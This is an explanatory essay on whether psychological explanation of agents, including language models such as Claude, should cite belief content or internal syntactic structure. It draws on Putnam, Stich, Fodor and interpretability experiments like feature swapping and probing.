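# Explaining AI systems by their beliefs or by their internal structure

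## Two ways to explain what an agent does

People usually explain what an agent does by citing what it believes and what it wants. A scientist who studies the agent's brain or program can explain the same act by citing its internal parts and how they affect one another. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about which of these descriptions a science of the mind should use in its laws. The argument now extends to language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time.

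Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude completed it with "8". One explanation is that Claude believed that the animal that spins webs is a spider, believed that spiders have eight legs, and wanted to complete the sentence correctly. Another is that the words of the sentence caused a certain pattern of numbers partway through Claude's processing, and that pattern, together with others, caused the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of the second explanation, in which the researchers replaced the pattern with another and Claude answered "6".

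They call the original pattern "spider" and the replacement "ant", names that already describe the patterns by what they stand for. Someone giving a purely causal account would have to call them "pattern P" and "pattern Q", but could still predict an 8 from P and a 6 from Q.

### Beliefs, contents and syntax

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) gives belief and desire as the standard cases. For example, he believes that 2+2=4 and wants Australia to win the Ashes. He adds credence, a numerical degree of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain.

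The content of a state such as a belief or goal is what it represents about the world, and English usually expresses it in a "that" clause. Attitude and content can vary separately. An AI system might believe that an earthquake has occurred, or it might have an earthquake as its goal, and the difference matters for people's safety. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to tell what it believes or aims to do. As Chalmers points out, the concepts *kill* and *humans* would both be active in a system that represented "don't kill humans".

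Belief ascription means saying in one's own words what an agent believes. If a historian writes that a Roman pilot believed the harbour was too shallow, the words "the harbour was too shallow" are the historian's, because the pilot spoke no English. Stephen Stich starts from this fact to argue that such descriptions depend on the person who gives them.

An intentional generalisation is a psychological law stated in terms of the contents of beliefs and desires. The most familiar one is that an agent who wants something, and believes that a certain act will bring it about, will tend to perform that act. Historians regularly rely on it. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, give the example of asking whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Both answers depend on the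 assumption that desires and beliefs with certain contents lead to certain kinds of act.

Stich and his opponent Jerry Fodor used "syntax" to mean the non-semantic properties of internal states on which the states' causal interactions depend, which has little to do with grammar. For example, a device might search its memory for a sentence P and a sentence "if P then Q", and write down Q whenever it finds both. The device only has to match shapes, so it works the same way whether P is about rain or taxes, and an engineer could describe everything it does without knowing which. In Claude's case, the syntax would consist of patterns of numbers and their effects on one another.

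### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is still the usual way to introduce the question of whether content depends only on what is inside the agent. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet much like Earth, except that the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst is not H₂O but a compound with a long formula, which he shortens to XYZ. Nobody can distinguish XYZ from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". Putnam then sets the story in 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry to find the difference. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue, yet Oscar₁'s word "water" is true of H₂O and Oscar₂'s is true of XYZ.

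Putnam argues that the word did not cover both liquids in 1750, because a speaker who points at a glass and calls its contents "water" means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as that. Investigators may take decades to discover which liquids are the same, and the speaker can be wrong about it in the meantime. Putnam also gives an example without science fiction. He cannot tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two are exactly the same, but when he says "elm" the word is still true only of elms.

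Putnam was writing about words, and he granted that the two Oscars were in the same psychological state. Other philosophers extended the argument to belief. On their view, Oscar₁ believes that there is water in the ocean and Oscar₂ does not, because Oscar₂'s belief is about XYZ. Such content is called wide because it depends partly on the environment. Narrow content depends only on the agent's internal states, so the two Oscars must share it. Chalmers suggests replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which comes close to expressing the narrow content.

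The words "wide" and "narrow" go back to the same paper, where Putnam applied them to psychological states. A narrow state presupposes the existence of nobody but its subject. Jealousy, as people ordinarily understand it, is wide, because nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Putnam called the assumption that only narrow states are properly psychological "methodological solipsism", and he thought that three centuries of failure in mentalistic psychology counted heavily against it. He did not insist on a single translation of the Twin Earth word, however. In Putnam (1982), *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, whether he treats it as different in meaning from ours depends on why he is interpreting the speaker.

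The case also applies to machines. Suppose engineers on each planet train a language model on texts written before 1750, and the two models end up with identical weights. They would answer every question about "water" in the same words. But if wide content is the right kind to ascribe, they would have beliefs about different liquids, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference.

### What researchers can see and change in a neural network

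A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. It then passes on the result, which is called its activation. A common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With incoming values of 1 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the sum is 2.5, so the activation is also 2.5. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1.5 and the activation would be 0.

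Training sets the weights. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats across trillions of words. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Chalmers connects this with an older distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a network, a standing belief like this would lie in the weights, and a current judgment would lie in the activations.

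At each layer, the model computes a list of activations for each token, which may contain thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a vector, h, and look for meaningful directions in the space of such vectors.

One way to look inside a model is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property off the activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. It may do so because it represents the subject as plural. To test this, a researcher records the activation vector h at one layer for many sentences with known singular or plural subjects, then fits a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also sorts new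 sentences correctly, the activations carry information about number.

A model might not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Researchers can settle whether it does with an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations or weights. They erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, leave as much else intact as possible, and check whether the verbs still agree with their subjects. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, and Millière and Buckner report that the erasure directly impaired agreement. Millière and Buckner also describe a test for whether the model has misrepresented something. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from the activations. If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject and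 that this caused the mistake.

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Reading the neurons one at a time does not help much either, because most of them respond to several unrelated things; researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so must spread each concept over many. The unit that researchers look for instead is the feature, a direction or pattern in the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without a list drawn up in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce the first network's activation vectors after passing them through a very wide middle layer in which almost every unit must stay at zero. In effect it rewrites each vector as a short sum,

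h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where the d's are fixed directions, one for each middle unit, and only a few of the f's differ from zero for any given input.

The best-known example, which Chalmers discusses, comes from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The largest autoencoder had 34 million middle units, of which around 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. The unit could also respond to other bridges. Training doesn't label the units, so somebody has to look at what activates each one and choose a label. When Claude itself acted as the interpreter, just under half of the units seemed interpretable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats such features as candidates that need a causal test as well as a plausible reading.

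In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of check to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a related tool. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The "Dallas" features appeared to activate "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features that favoured naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. The paper's examples are selected successes, and the method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

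The "spider" pattern was derived in yet another way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations at one layer alters what the model is likely to write, now or later, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives them a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "spider" direction is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. To swap "spider" and "ant", they measure how strongly the activations point along each direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. The researchers call the tool imperfect, partly because it looks for concepts that fit into a single token, and many do not.

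### Whether, what, and which laws

People who argue over whether Claude "really" believes that spiders have eight legs tend to conflate three questions: whether the system has beliefs, what the content of any beliefs it has is, and whether the laws that describe the system should mention that content.

Millière and Buckner find a range of opinions on whether language models have beliefs. At one end is the view that ascribing beliefs to them is a category error, and at the other is the view that our everyday habit of treating models as answering questions already justifies it. People who agree that a system represents something can still disagree about what it represents. For example, a frog has a neural state that is caused by flies and occasionally by bees. The state might represent a fly, or it might represent a fly-or-bee, in which case the frog is never mistaken.

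Stich and Fodor disagree about the laws, and answers to the other questions do not obviously settle their dispute. Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish the claim that beliefs do not exist from the claim that a mature science will not refer to them, and they remark that explicit arguments from one to the other are hard to find. A gardener can truly say that a flower bed is full of weeds, yet botany has no laws about weeds, because what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants to grow. Someone could similarly hold that people have beliefs but that science has no laws about them. Conversely, a researcher who doubts that any machine has a mind may still want laws stated in terms of content. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees, in a sense of "represents" and "goal" that requires no mind.

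For the spider sentence, a law over content might be that a model that has identified the animal as an X, and must give its number of legs, outputs the number it believes Xs have. A law over internal structure might be that when pattern P is strong at certain layers and pattern R is also strong, the token "8" receives the highest score. The content law also covers ants and crabs, and it could hold for another model with very different internal numbers, but it requires "spider" to be a fair description of what P does. The structural law doesn't require that description, but as stated it applies to only one network.

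Stich opened the debate with "Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis" (1978), in which he used exact replicas of people to argue that a psychology of internal states has no place for belief as we ordinarily ascribe it. In "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980), whose title borrows a phrase from Putnam, Fodor agreed that mental processes respond only to the formal properties of representations, but he kept content in the laws of psychology. Stich proposed stating those laws in terms of syntax alone in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), and Fodor defended laws stated in terms of content at length in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The question has returned with language models, because they give experimenters something Stich and Fodor did not have, a fluent speaker whose every internal state can be recorded and altered.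 Chalmers considers the objection that algorithmic facts could in principle explain everything an AI system does, and replies, much as Fodor did about people, that such an explanation may miss generalisations.

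## Stich's case that belief ascription depends on the ascriber

Stich recommends that psychology state its laws in terms of syntax rather than content. His case against content relies on an account of what people do when they say what somebody believes, which he gives in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, mainly in the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*. There he describes the everyday concept of belief, much as an anthropologist might describe the concepts of another society. He leaves open whether anything in people's heads corresponds to it.

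### What it means to say that someone believes something

On the theory that Stich starts from, someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" makes two claims. The first is that Andrea is in a state that works the way beliefs generally do. Perception or inference produces the state, and it combines with her desires to produce new desires and eventually actions. The second claim identifies which belief it is, by saying that it has the same content as the belief the speaker himself would express with the words "lead floats on mercury".

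Stich keeps this outline but revises it in several places. People ascribe beliefs they do not share, and they can ascribe a belief that nobody has ever sincerely voiced, such as the belief that Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles, so the comparison has to be hypothetical. Most of what people assert is sincere, and Stich assumes that sincere assertions have a typical causal history in which one belief plays the central part. A man who says that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta may be answering a question on one occasion and correcting a friend on another. Different beliefs about the conversation help to cause his words each time, but the belief about Ouagadougou is present on both occasions. Someone who ascribes the belief that p indicates the state that would play this central part if he now said "p" and meant it.

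Stich borrows from the philosopher Donald Davidson the idea that someone who ascribes a belief is putting on a small performance. The word "that" in "he believes that" points to the words after it, much as "that" in "the sergeant went like that" points to a gesture, and the context determines what the performance means. If a man is pacing outside a bank and a friend explains, "He believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank," listeners take "bank" to mean the financial institution, not the side of a river.

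The revision that matters most for the later argument replaces sameness of content with similarity. Stich says that the more physics a child knows, the better the case for saying he believes that E = mc², but there is no natural place to draw a line. The answer also depends on why someone is asking. Suppose two quiz-show producers want a grand-prize question that a child named Alice will get wrong, and one of them rejects Einstein's equation because "she knows that". If Alice had to use the equation to solve a problem, most people would say that she doesn't really believe it. Judgements of similarity commonly depend on context in this way. People who have been discussing climate will say that the USSR is more like Canada than like Cuba, while people who have been discussing political systems will say the reverse.

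For Stich, "S believes that p" means roughly that S is in a state similar to the one that would play the central part in causing me to say "p" if I now said it sincerely. The speaker's own state is the standard of comparison, and the conversation he is having determines what counts as similar.

### How beliefs can be alike

Stich names three main respects in which beliefs can resemble each other, and allows that there may be more. The basic one is causal pattern, which two beliefs share if they would interact in similar ways with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. They can be alike in some of these ways and not in others. One of Stich's stories is about Peter, a colour-blind man who starts out as a shop clerk. At first the story dwells on his eyesight, and it sounds right to say that he does not really believe that a certain ball is red. Later he is a night watchman, and the puzzle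 is how he could have acted so stupidly when he believed that the red lever would prevent an explosion. Here it sounds fine to say that he has a belief about a red lever, because his reasoning matters and his eyesight hardly does.

Two beliefs are ideologically similar to the extent that the people who hold them have similar other beliefs. Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois. They agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of abstract art. We would say they believe the same thing if we were discussing class, but we might not if we were discussing painting.

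Beliefs are similar in reference if the words that express them stand for the same things. Tom, a present-day American, and Dick, a Victorian Englishman, each remember a few facts about a man they know only as "Ike", and the facts happen to be the same. But Tom's information goes back to Dwight Eisenhower and Dick's to Reginald Angell-James, and Stich judges that their beliefs differ. Reference may also depend on how the speaker's community uses a word. An Englishman who says "Chicory is bitter" means the plant Americans call endive, so an American can usually report him as believing that endive is bitter. On a quiz show, where the Englishman's exact words count, that report would sound wrong. Putnam's two Oscars are alike inside but call different liquids "water", so their beliefs differ only in reference.

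These respects can conflict. In another of Stich's stories, a KGB agent called Boris A. Nogoodnik attacks a spy named Grimes and plants clues that incriminate an émigré, Boris B. Nogoodnik. Grimes recognises his attacker and, before he dies, tells the FBI man Edgar that Boris Nogoodnik did it. Edgar, who has heard of neither Boris, follows the clues to the émigré's house. Edgar got the name from Grimes, who meant Boris A., yet it seems clear that Edgar believes Boris B. is the killer, because nearly everything else he believes about the killer fits Boris B.

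Stich argues that how strict a judgment of similarity is depends on the setting. He is answering the objection that similarity is too loose a notion to explain belief reports, since changing a single word can make a true report false. A gallery visitor who calls a Velázquez and a Rembrandt very similar would not withdraw the remark if the Rembrandt lacked its earrings. An expert who says the same of the Rembrandt and a forgery after examining them under a microscope would withdraw it over that difference. Belief reports can be as exact as the expert's remark, but Stich thinks this requires a believer whose language and beliefs are already close to the speaker's.

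### Mrs T

The case that philosophers remember, that of Mrs T, comes from the preceding chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs T was a real person who worked for Stich's family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story and explained how the assassination had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting and who had won a Senate race. Then she forgot how the Senate differs from the House, what the president does, and who George Washington was.

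Stich recounts the gist of a conversation with Mrs T some weeks before her death. When asked what had happened to McKinley, she said that he was assassinated, but she could not remember whether he was alive or dead. She did not know what an assassination was, or whether people who have been assassinated die. She no longer remembered what dying was, and could not say whether she herself had died. She was still sure that McKinley was assassinated.

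Nearly everyone Stich asked said that the woman no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. To simplify the case, he supposes that her illness erased beliefs and left the rest of her mind intact. Her remaining state then has the same narrow causal role as before, meaning that it would still interact in the same ways with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states if she had them. If she regained her beliefs about death and presidents, she would draw the same conclusions as she did before the illness. Only the beliefs surrounding the state have changed. If people stop ascribing the belief for that reason, everyday ascription is holistic, meaning that it depends on the subject's whole network of related beliefs. The change was also gradual, because the state became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated and did not stop being that belief on any particular day.

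In the following chapter Stich puts the same woman in a different setting. She sees her husband wired to a chair, apparently suffering electric shocks, and hears that she can stop them by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated or the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. It is very hard not to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated. She remembers no more than she did before, but the question is now about what she infers and does.

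Stich also reverses the case. He imagines future scientists with a theory that nobody alive today could follow, one of whose principles is the sentence "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." By accident, the sentence ends up in the head of Paul, who lives today and knows nothing else of the theory. He may even say it aloud sometimes. Paul hardly seems to believe the sentence, although his state has the same causal potential as the scientists' state. Experimenters can now look for something like Paul's or Mrs T's condition in language models.

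### Children, distant cultures and animals

Both cases are extreme, but Stich thinks ordinary ones are similar. When his eight-year-old son says that E = mc², the belief he expresses seems very different from a physicist's. If the boy grows up to be a physicist, the difference between his early belief and his later one may come entirely from the related beliefs he has acquired.

The trouble is worse with people of other cultures, because their words can seem easy to translate. The anthropologist Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer believe that a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. On Stich's account, a listener has to imagine saying such a thing sincerely, and first imagines having gone mad. This would explain why people who hear of such beliefs tend to suspect that the believers cannot reason. Someone who learns more about Nuer life may instead imagine a different set of surrounding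 beliefs, in which the remark makes sense. Both ways of imagining it undermine the original report, because we hesitate to use our sentences for the beliefs of someone whose reasoning has broken down or whose beliefs are almost all different from ours. Anthropologists often keep the native term and explain at length how it connects with other beliefs and practices, and Stich thinks there is no shorter way to describe such beliefs.

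Davidson argued that we have no grounds for crediting people with beliefs if we cannot translate what they say or assign content to what they think. Stich doubts this. He imagines a chain of people, each with beliefs much like his neighbour's, that starts with us and ends with somebody we cannot interpret. The last person could still have states that arise from perception and guide action, and might cope with the world better than we do.

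Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, finds good arguments on both sides of the question. When a man fetches a beer from the refrigerator, we explain it by saying that he wanted one and had seen his wife put some there. We can explain a dog's search for a bone in the same way, and since dogs and people are closely related, it would be remarkable if beliefs explained only what people do. On the other hand, when a dog named Fido paws at the spot where his master buried a meaty bone, it seems wrong to say he believes that a meaty bone is buried in the yard. Fido doesn't know what bones do in a body, would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear, and would be fooled by a plastic bone with the right flavouring. We would not credit a person that ignorant with the concept of a bone.

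David Armstrong, another philosopher, thought that this showed only how little we know about dogs, and that generations of research might reveal what they believe. Stich replies by imagining that the research is complete. Scientists have a list of geometric and chemical properties, P₁ to Pₙ, such that Fido treats an object as a bone when and only when it has all of them. They still cannot say that Fido believes there is an object with P₁ to Pₙ in front of him, since nobody could believe that without knowing a lot of geometry and chemistry. Stich concludes that the obstacle is our way of assigning content, which requires the subject to have a network of beliefs that largely matches our own. Davidson had said something similar, but he required the subject's beliefs to be mostly true, whereas Stich requires them to agree with the ascriber's. Stich points out that a creature with no false beliefs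 would be just as hard to describe if it lacked most of ours.

People expect a belief to have both a certain causal role and a content that someone can state. Fido has states with the right causal role, but nobody can say what their content is. Stich thinks the everyday concept of belief does not settle whether animals like Fido have beliefs, and he ends by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

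Newen and Starzak (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject Stich's argument, partly because they think it over-intellectualises how people ascribe beliefs to one another. This objection has some merit. In the 1983 book, Stich says that we would credit him with the belief that wallabies are marsupials, although he cannot tell a wallaby from various other kangaroo-shaped animals. He explains that he belongs to a community whose use of the word "wallaby" fixes what he is talking about, and Fido belongs to no such community. That difference is real, but it implies that Fido's ignorance cannot be the whole reason why his beliefs are hard to state.

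### From ascriptions to laws

All of this concerns how people talk about belief, and a further argument has to connect it with science. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, summarises that argument as a charge of parochialism: if content reflects how similar the subject is to the ascriber, then a psychology built on content will miss generalisations about children, people of remote cultures, people with perceptual or cognitive impairments, and higher animals.

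1. To say that S believes that p is to say that S's state resembles, in the respects that matter in the context, the state that would lie behind the speaker's own sincere "p".
2. Ascriptions of belief are therefore vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer.
3. A psychology whose laws mention content must sort mental states in the way these everyday ascriptions do.
4. Some minds have states that resemble the psychologist's too little for any of the psychologist's sentences to describe them.
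5. Some regularities in how beliefs arise, combine and lead to action hold in those minds as well as in the psychologist's.
6. Laws stated over content will therefore miss some regularities.

Mrs T shows how premises 4 and 5 can hold together. One psychological law is that people who believe p, and believe that if p then q, tend to conclude q. Mrs T does this when she is in front of the buttons. But the law covers her only if she believes some p, and most people, given her memory loss, say that she does not believe McKinley was assassinated. No other English sentence fits her state better. A psychologist must then either exclude her from a law that she obeys or change the standard of similarity so that she counts as having the belief.

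Stich's argument depends most on its third premise. Ordinary talk of heat is also vague and relative to the observer, but this has not held physics back, because physicists do not have to sort things by how warm they feel. Stich needs a reason why psychologists could not improve on everyday content in the same way. Marras's critical notice of the book, *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, describes the thesis as the claim that the everyday sorting of mental states is "irremediably" vague and relative. Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that it is vague and relative, but not that it is irremediably so. Stich comes closest to giving the missing reason in his 1979 paper. He argues there that if a state had to have specifiable content to be a belief, the line between beliefs and other belief-like states would depend on how similar they are to our own beliefs, and not on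 anything that explains behaviour. He concludes that a science would do best to drop content, but this follows only if the only kind of content is the kind we can specify in our sentences.

### Objections and replies

Several philosophers have complained that Stich confuses beliefs with ascriptions of beliefs. Aydede, in a footnote that also cites Fodor and Michael Devitt, calls this a major mistake. Whether people call a road steep depends on whether they are driving or cycling, but its gradient does not. Similarly, Mrs T's state might have a definite content regardless of how willing we are to put it into words, and psychologists could state their laws in terms of that content.

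The best reply comes from Stich's discussion of Mrs T. When philosophers asked him what the content of her belief was, if not that McKinley was assassinated, he answered that the question made no sense until somebody defined "content". In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* he holds that everyday psychology has sentences for describing beliefs but no notion of a separate content that those sentences might get right or wrong. He can grant that the state in Mrs T's head exists whatever anyone says about it. But a law has to cover a class of states, and the class "beliefs that McKinley was assassinated" depends on the ascriber, as the class of weeds depends on the gardener.

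This answers the objection only provisionally. Roads have gradients because a surveyor can measure them without consulting cyclists. If someone can likewise explain what fixes a state's content without relying on anyone's readiness to use a sentence, premise 3 will fail. Fodor tried to give such an explanation. Stich's account of ascription doesn't show that this is impossible, but the objection is incomplete until someone succeeds.

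In *Replies to Critics*, Stich raises a more practical worry about his own view, which is that sciences seem to manage well enough with everyday content. He admits that in 1983 he naively assumed that all serious psychology would turn into computational theories. Instead, psychologists made striking discoveries about biases in how people form beliefs and preferences. Others studied how children come to understand mental states, and why children with disorders such as autism do not. Researchers in both areas routinely describe what people believe and want. Stich finds it puzzling that this work does so well if everyday content is as vague and relative as he had argued. Claire Hewson, a cognitive scientist, had offered part of an explanation in 1994, in *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief*. She points out that the everyday concept has to serve many practical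 purposes, so one would expect context to affect it, but scientists may still be able to extract a coherent notion from it.

A defender of Stich could say that these sciences may not use the everyday notion of content. Robert Cummins had argued that computational theories of cognition rely on a different one, and Stich notes that almost nobody has examined social or developmental psychology with the same care. A defender could add that much of this research concerns adults who speak the researchers' language and share most of their beliefs. Among such people the standard of similarity can be strict and stable, like that of the expert with the forgery, and parochialism would not show. This second defence is weak for developmental psychology, whose subjects include the children whose beliefs are supposed to be hard to state. And in a review called *Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics*, Stich places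 the burden of argument on the critics of commonsense psychology, who have to show that no respectable science could use its categories. The record of these sciences makes it hard to maintain that laws stated in terms of content are useless, though it doesn't refute the claim that such laws miss something in unfamiliar minds.

Stich later acknowledged that his only evidence about how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs had been his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students. He had come to distrust this method because a growing body of research suggested that the intuitions of academic philosophers, who are mostly white, Western and male, often differ from other people's.

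Hewson had already tested one of the 1983 cases, Stich's story of Tom, Dick and the two Ikes. She gave 150 people, most of them recruited by email, versions of this story and one other, and asked whether the characters had the same belief or different ones. Stich had expected people to say that the beliefs in his story were different, but 40% said they were the same, 37% said they were different, and 23% gave no clear answer. In the other story, Sara sees Jim dressed up like his twin brother Sam, while her counterpart Jane sees Sam himself, and both think "there goes Sam". Here 69% said that the beliefs were the same. Hewson concludes that people lean towards sorting beliefs by narrow causal role. The twins story is poor evidence for that, however, because Stich could also count the two beliefs as the same. Both women ordinarily use "Sam" as a name for Sam, so there is a good case that their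 beliefs share a reference.

The even split over Ike can also be read as support for Stich. Tom's and Dick's beliefs are alike in causal pattern but differ in reference, and if the concept of belief depends on both, people might well be divided. Many of Hewson's respondents said they could not answer without knowing what else the men believed, as one would expect if ideological similarity matters. But if context can explain any result, Stich's account needs a test that varies the context. Hewson ran such a test by telling some participants that the purpose was to predict behaviour, which should have drawn attention to causal pattern, and found no significant effect. She did not ask about Mrs T, and with eight questionnaires spread over 150 people, fewer than forty would have read any one version, so she could have missed a modest effect.

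If further surveys found that different groups disagree about Mrs T, Stich could no longer claim to have described a single concept that everyone shares, as premise 1 requires. But the disagreement would be further evidence for his view that what a person counts as believing depends on who is ascribing the belief.

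## Stich's proposal to state psychological laws over syntax

If everyday content is a poor vocabulary for psychological laws, psychologists need a different one. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich proposes a "Syntactic Theory of the Mind". He keeps internal states that work much as beliefs and desires do, and laws about how these states arise and interact, but the laws never mention what the states are about.

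### How the theory works

*Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011, first published in 1991) restates the proposal. The theorist chooses a class of abstract objects that have a formal structure, such as the formulas F, G and F→G of a logical language. The theorist then supposes that every creature the theory covers has internal states that help cause its behaviour, and that these states can be paired with formulas. The theory's laws identify each state by its formula. The pairing is good if the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the formulas.

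Suppose a person has brain states N₁, N₂ and N₃, and N₃ follows whenever N₁ and N₂ occur together. The theorist can pair N₁ with F→G, N₂ with F and N₃ with G, because a rule of logic allows G to be derived from F→G and F. With only three states, the pairing is not evidence of anything, since many other pairings would fit. It becomes informative when it fits hundreds of states, so that, for example, N₃ and the state paired with G→H together lead to the state paired with H. The state paired with F may be physically quite different in another person, since Stich requires only that each person have some such pairing. He does not claim that the brain contains anything like written sentences.

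He calls the belief-like states B-states and the desire-like ones D-states. Some of his laws link stimuli at the sense organs to B-states, others link B-states and D-states to one another, and the rest link both to bodily movements. A law about reasoning shows how this differs from a psychology of content. Stated over content, it is:

> If someone believes that if p then q, and comes to believe that p, she will typically come to believe that q.

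Stated over syntax, it becomes:

> If someone has a B-state with the formula F→G, and comes to have a B-state with the formula F, she will typically come to have a B-state with the formula G.

The two look alike, but p and q stand for things that can be true or false, whereas F and G stand only for strings of symbols. The arrow is a mark in a formal rule and does not mean "if", so a star could replace it.

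What makes a state the one for F and not the one for G is its narrow causal role. Aydede makes this exact with a standard logical technique. He writes the whole theory as one long sentence,

T[s₁, s₂, …, B(δ₁), B(δ₂), …, D(δ₁), D(δ₂), …, m₁, m₂, …],

where the s's are types of stimulus, the m's are types of movement, and the δ's are formulas. B(δ₁) is the kind of physical state that serves as the B-state with formula δ₁, and D works likewise for D-states. He then replaces B and D with variables:

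∃u ∃v T[s₁, s₂, …, u(δ₁), u(δ₂), …, v(δ₁), v(δ₂), …, m₁, m₂, …].

In words, there is some way of assigning physical states to formulas that makes all the laws true together. B is defined as the assignment u that does this. A formula is therefore only an index for whatever state occupies a certain place in the causal network. Since real brains are unlikely to fit every law, Stich requires only that a state obey a substantial number of them, and he admits that this leaves the types somewhat vague.

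### The argument from duplicates

Stich had another reason for leaving content out of the laws, which does not depend on his account of ascription. In the 1983 book he asks what would happen if an exact physical duplicate took a person's place. The duplicate would move and speak just as the person would have, so whatever is true of the person but not of the duplicate seems irrelevant to psychology. The duplicate could not sell the person's car, however, because he wouldn't own it. Stich handles such exceptions by having psychology explain behaviour only under descriptions that also fit the duplicate, such as signing a form.

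The argument goes back to Stich's *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), which calls its main premise the principle of psychological autonomy. According to this principle, psychological explanations may appeal only to properties that a person shares with every exact duplicate. In philosophical terms, these properties must supervene on the person's current, internal, physical properties, meaning that two people who are alike in those physical respects cannot differ psychologically. The principle excludes knowledge, for example. If Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number, his belief helps to explain his answer. He would have written the same thing if the person who told him had only been guessing, even though he would then have believed it without knowing it.

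The other premise is that two people do not have the same belief if one's belief is true and the other's is false. Stich describes pairs of people who are physically alike but whose beliefs differ in truth value. He believes that he has tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962, and his newly made duplicate also believes that he has tasted one, though the duplicate has never tasted any wine. If technicians had frozen Stich in 1978 and thawed him in Iceland a century or two later, he would still have believed, now falsely, that it was the twentieth century and that there were strawberry farms nearby. In another example, set in 1700, a man on Earth and a man on Twin Earth each hear from a trusted source that lizards dissolve in "water". No lizard dissolves in H₂O, but some dissolve in XYZ, the "water" of Twin Earth, so only the man on Twin Earth has a true belief.

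If both premises hold, psychological laws cannot mention the property of believing that lizards dissolve in water, or most beliefs about oneself, other people, or one's place and time. Stich concluded that laws about beliefs would leave out so many everyday explanations that there was little reason to expect any such laws, though he did not conclude that there are none. *Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science* (1990) classes the 1983 version among Stich's more general arguments, which target any theory that uses content, not just theories of belief and desire.

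The premise about truth faces an apparent counterexample, which Stich discusses in an appendix to the 1978 paper. Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election. They can't both be right, but it is natural to say that they have the same belief. Stich therefore rests the premise on a theory that treats believing as a relation to an abstract object that represents the world as being a certain way. Other critics, including Tyler Burge, rejected the autonomy principle and denied that psychology is limited to what duplicates share.

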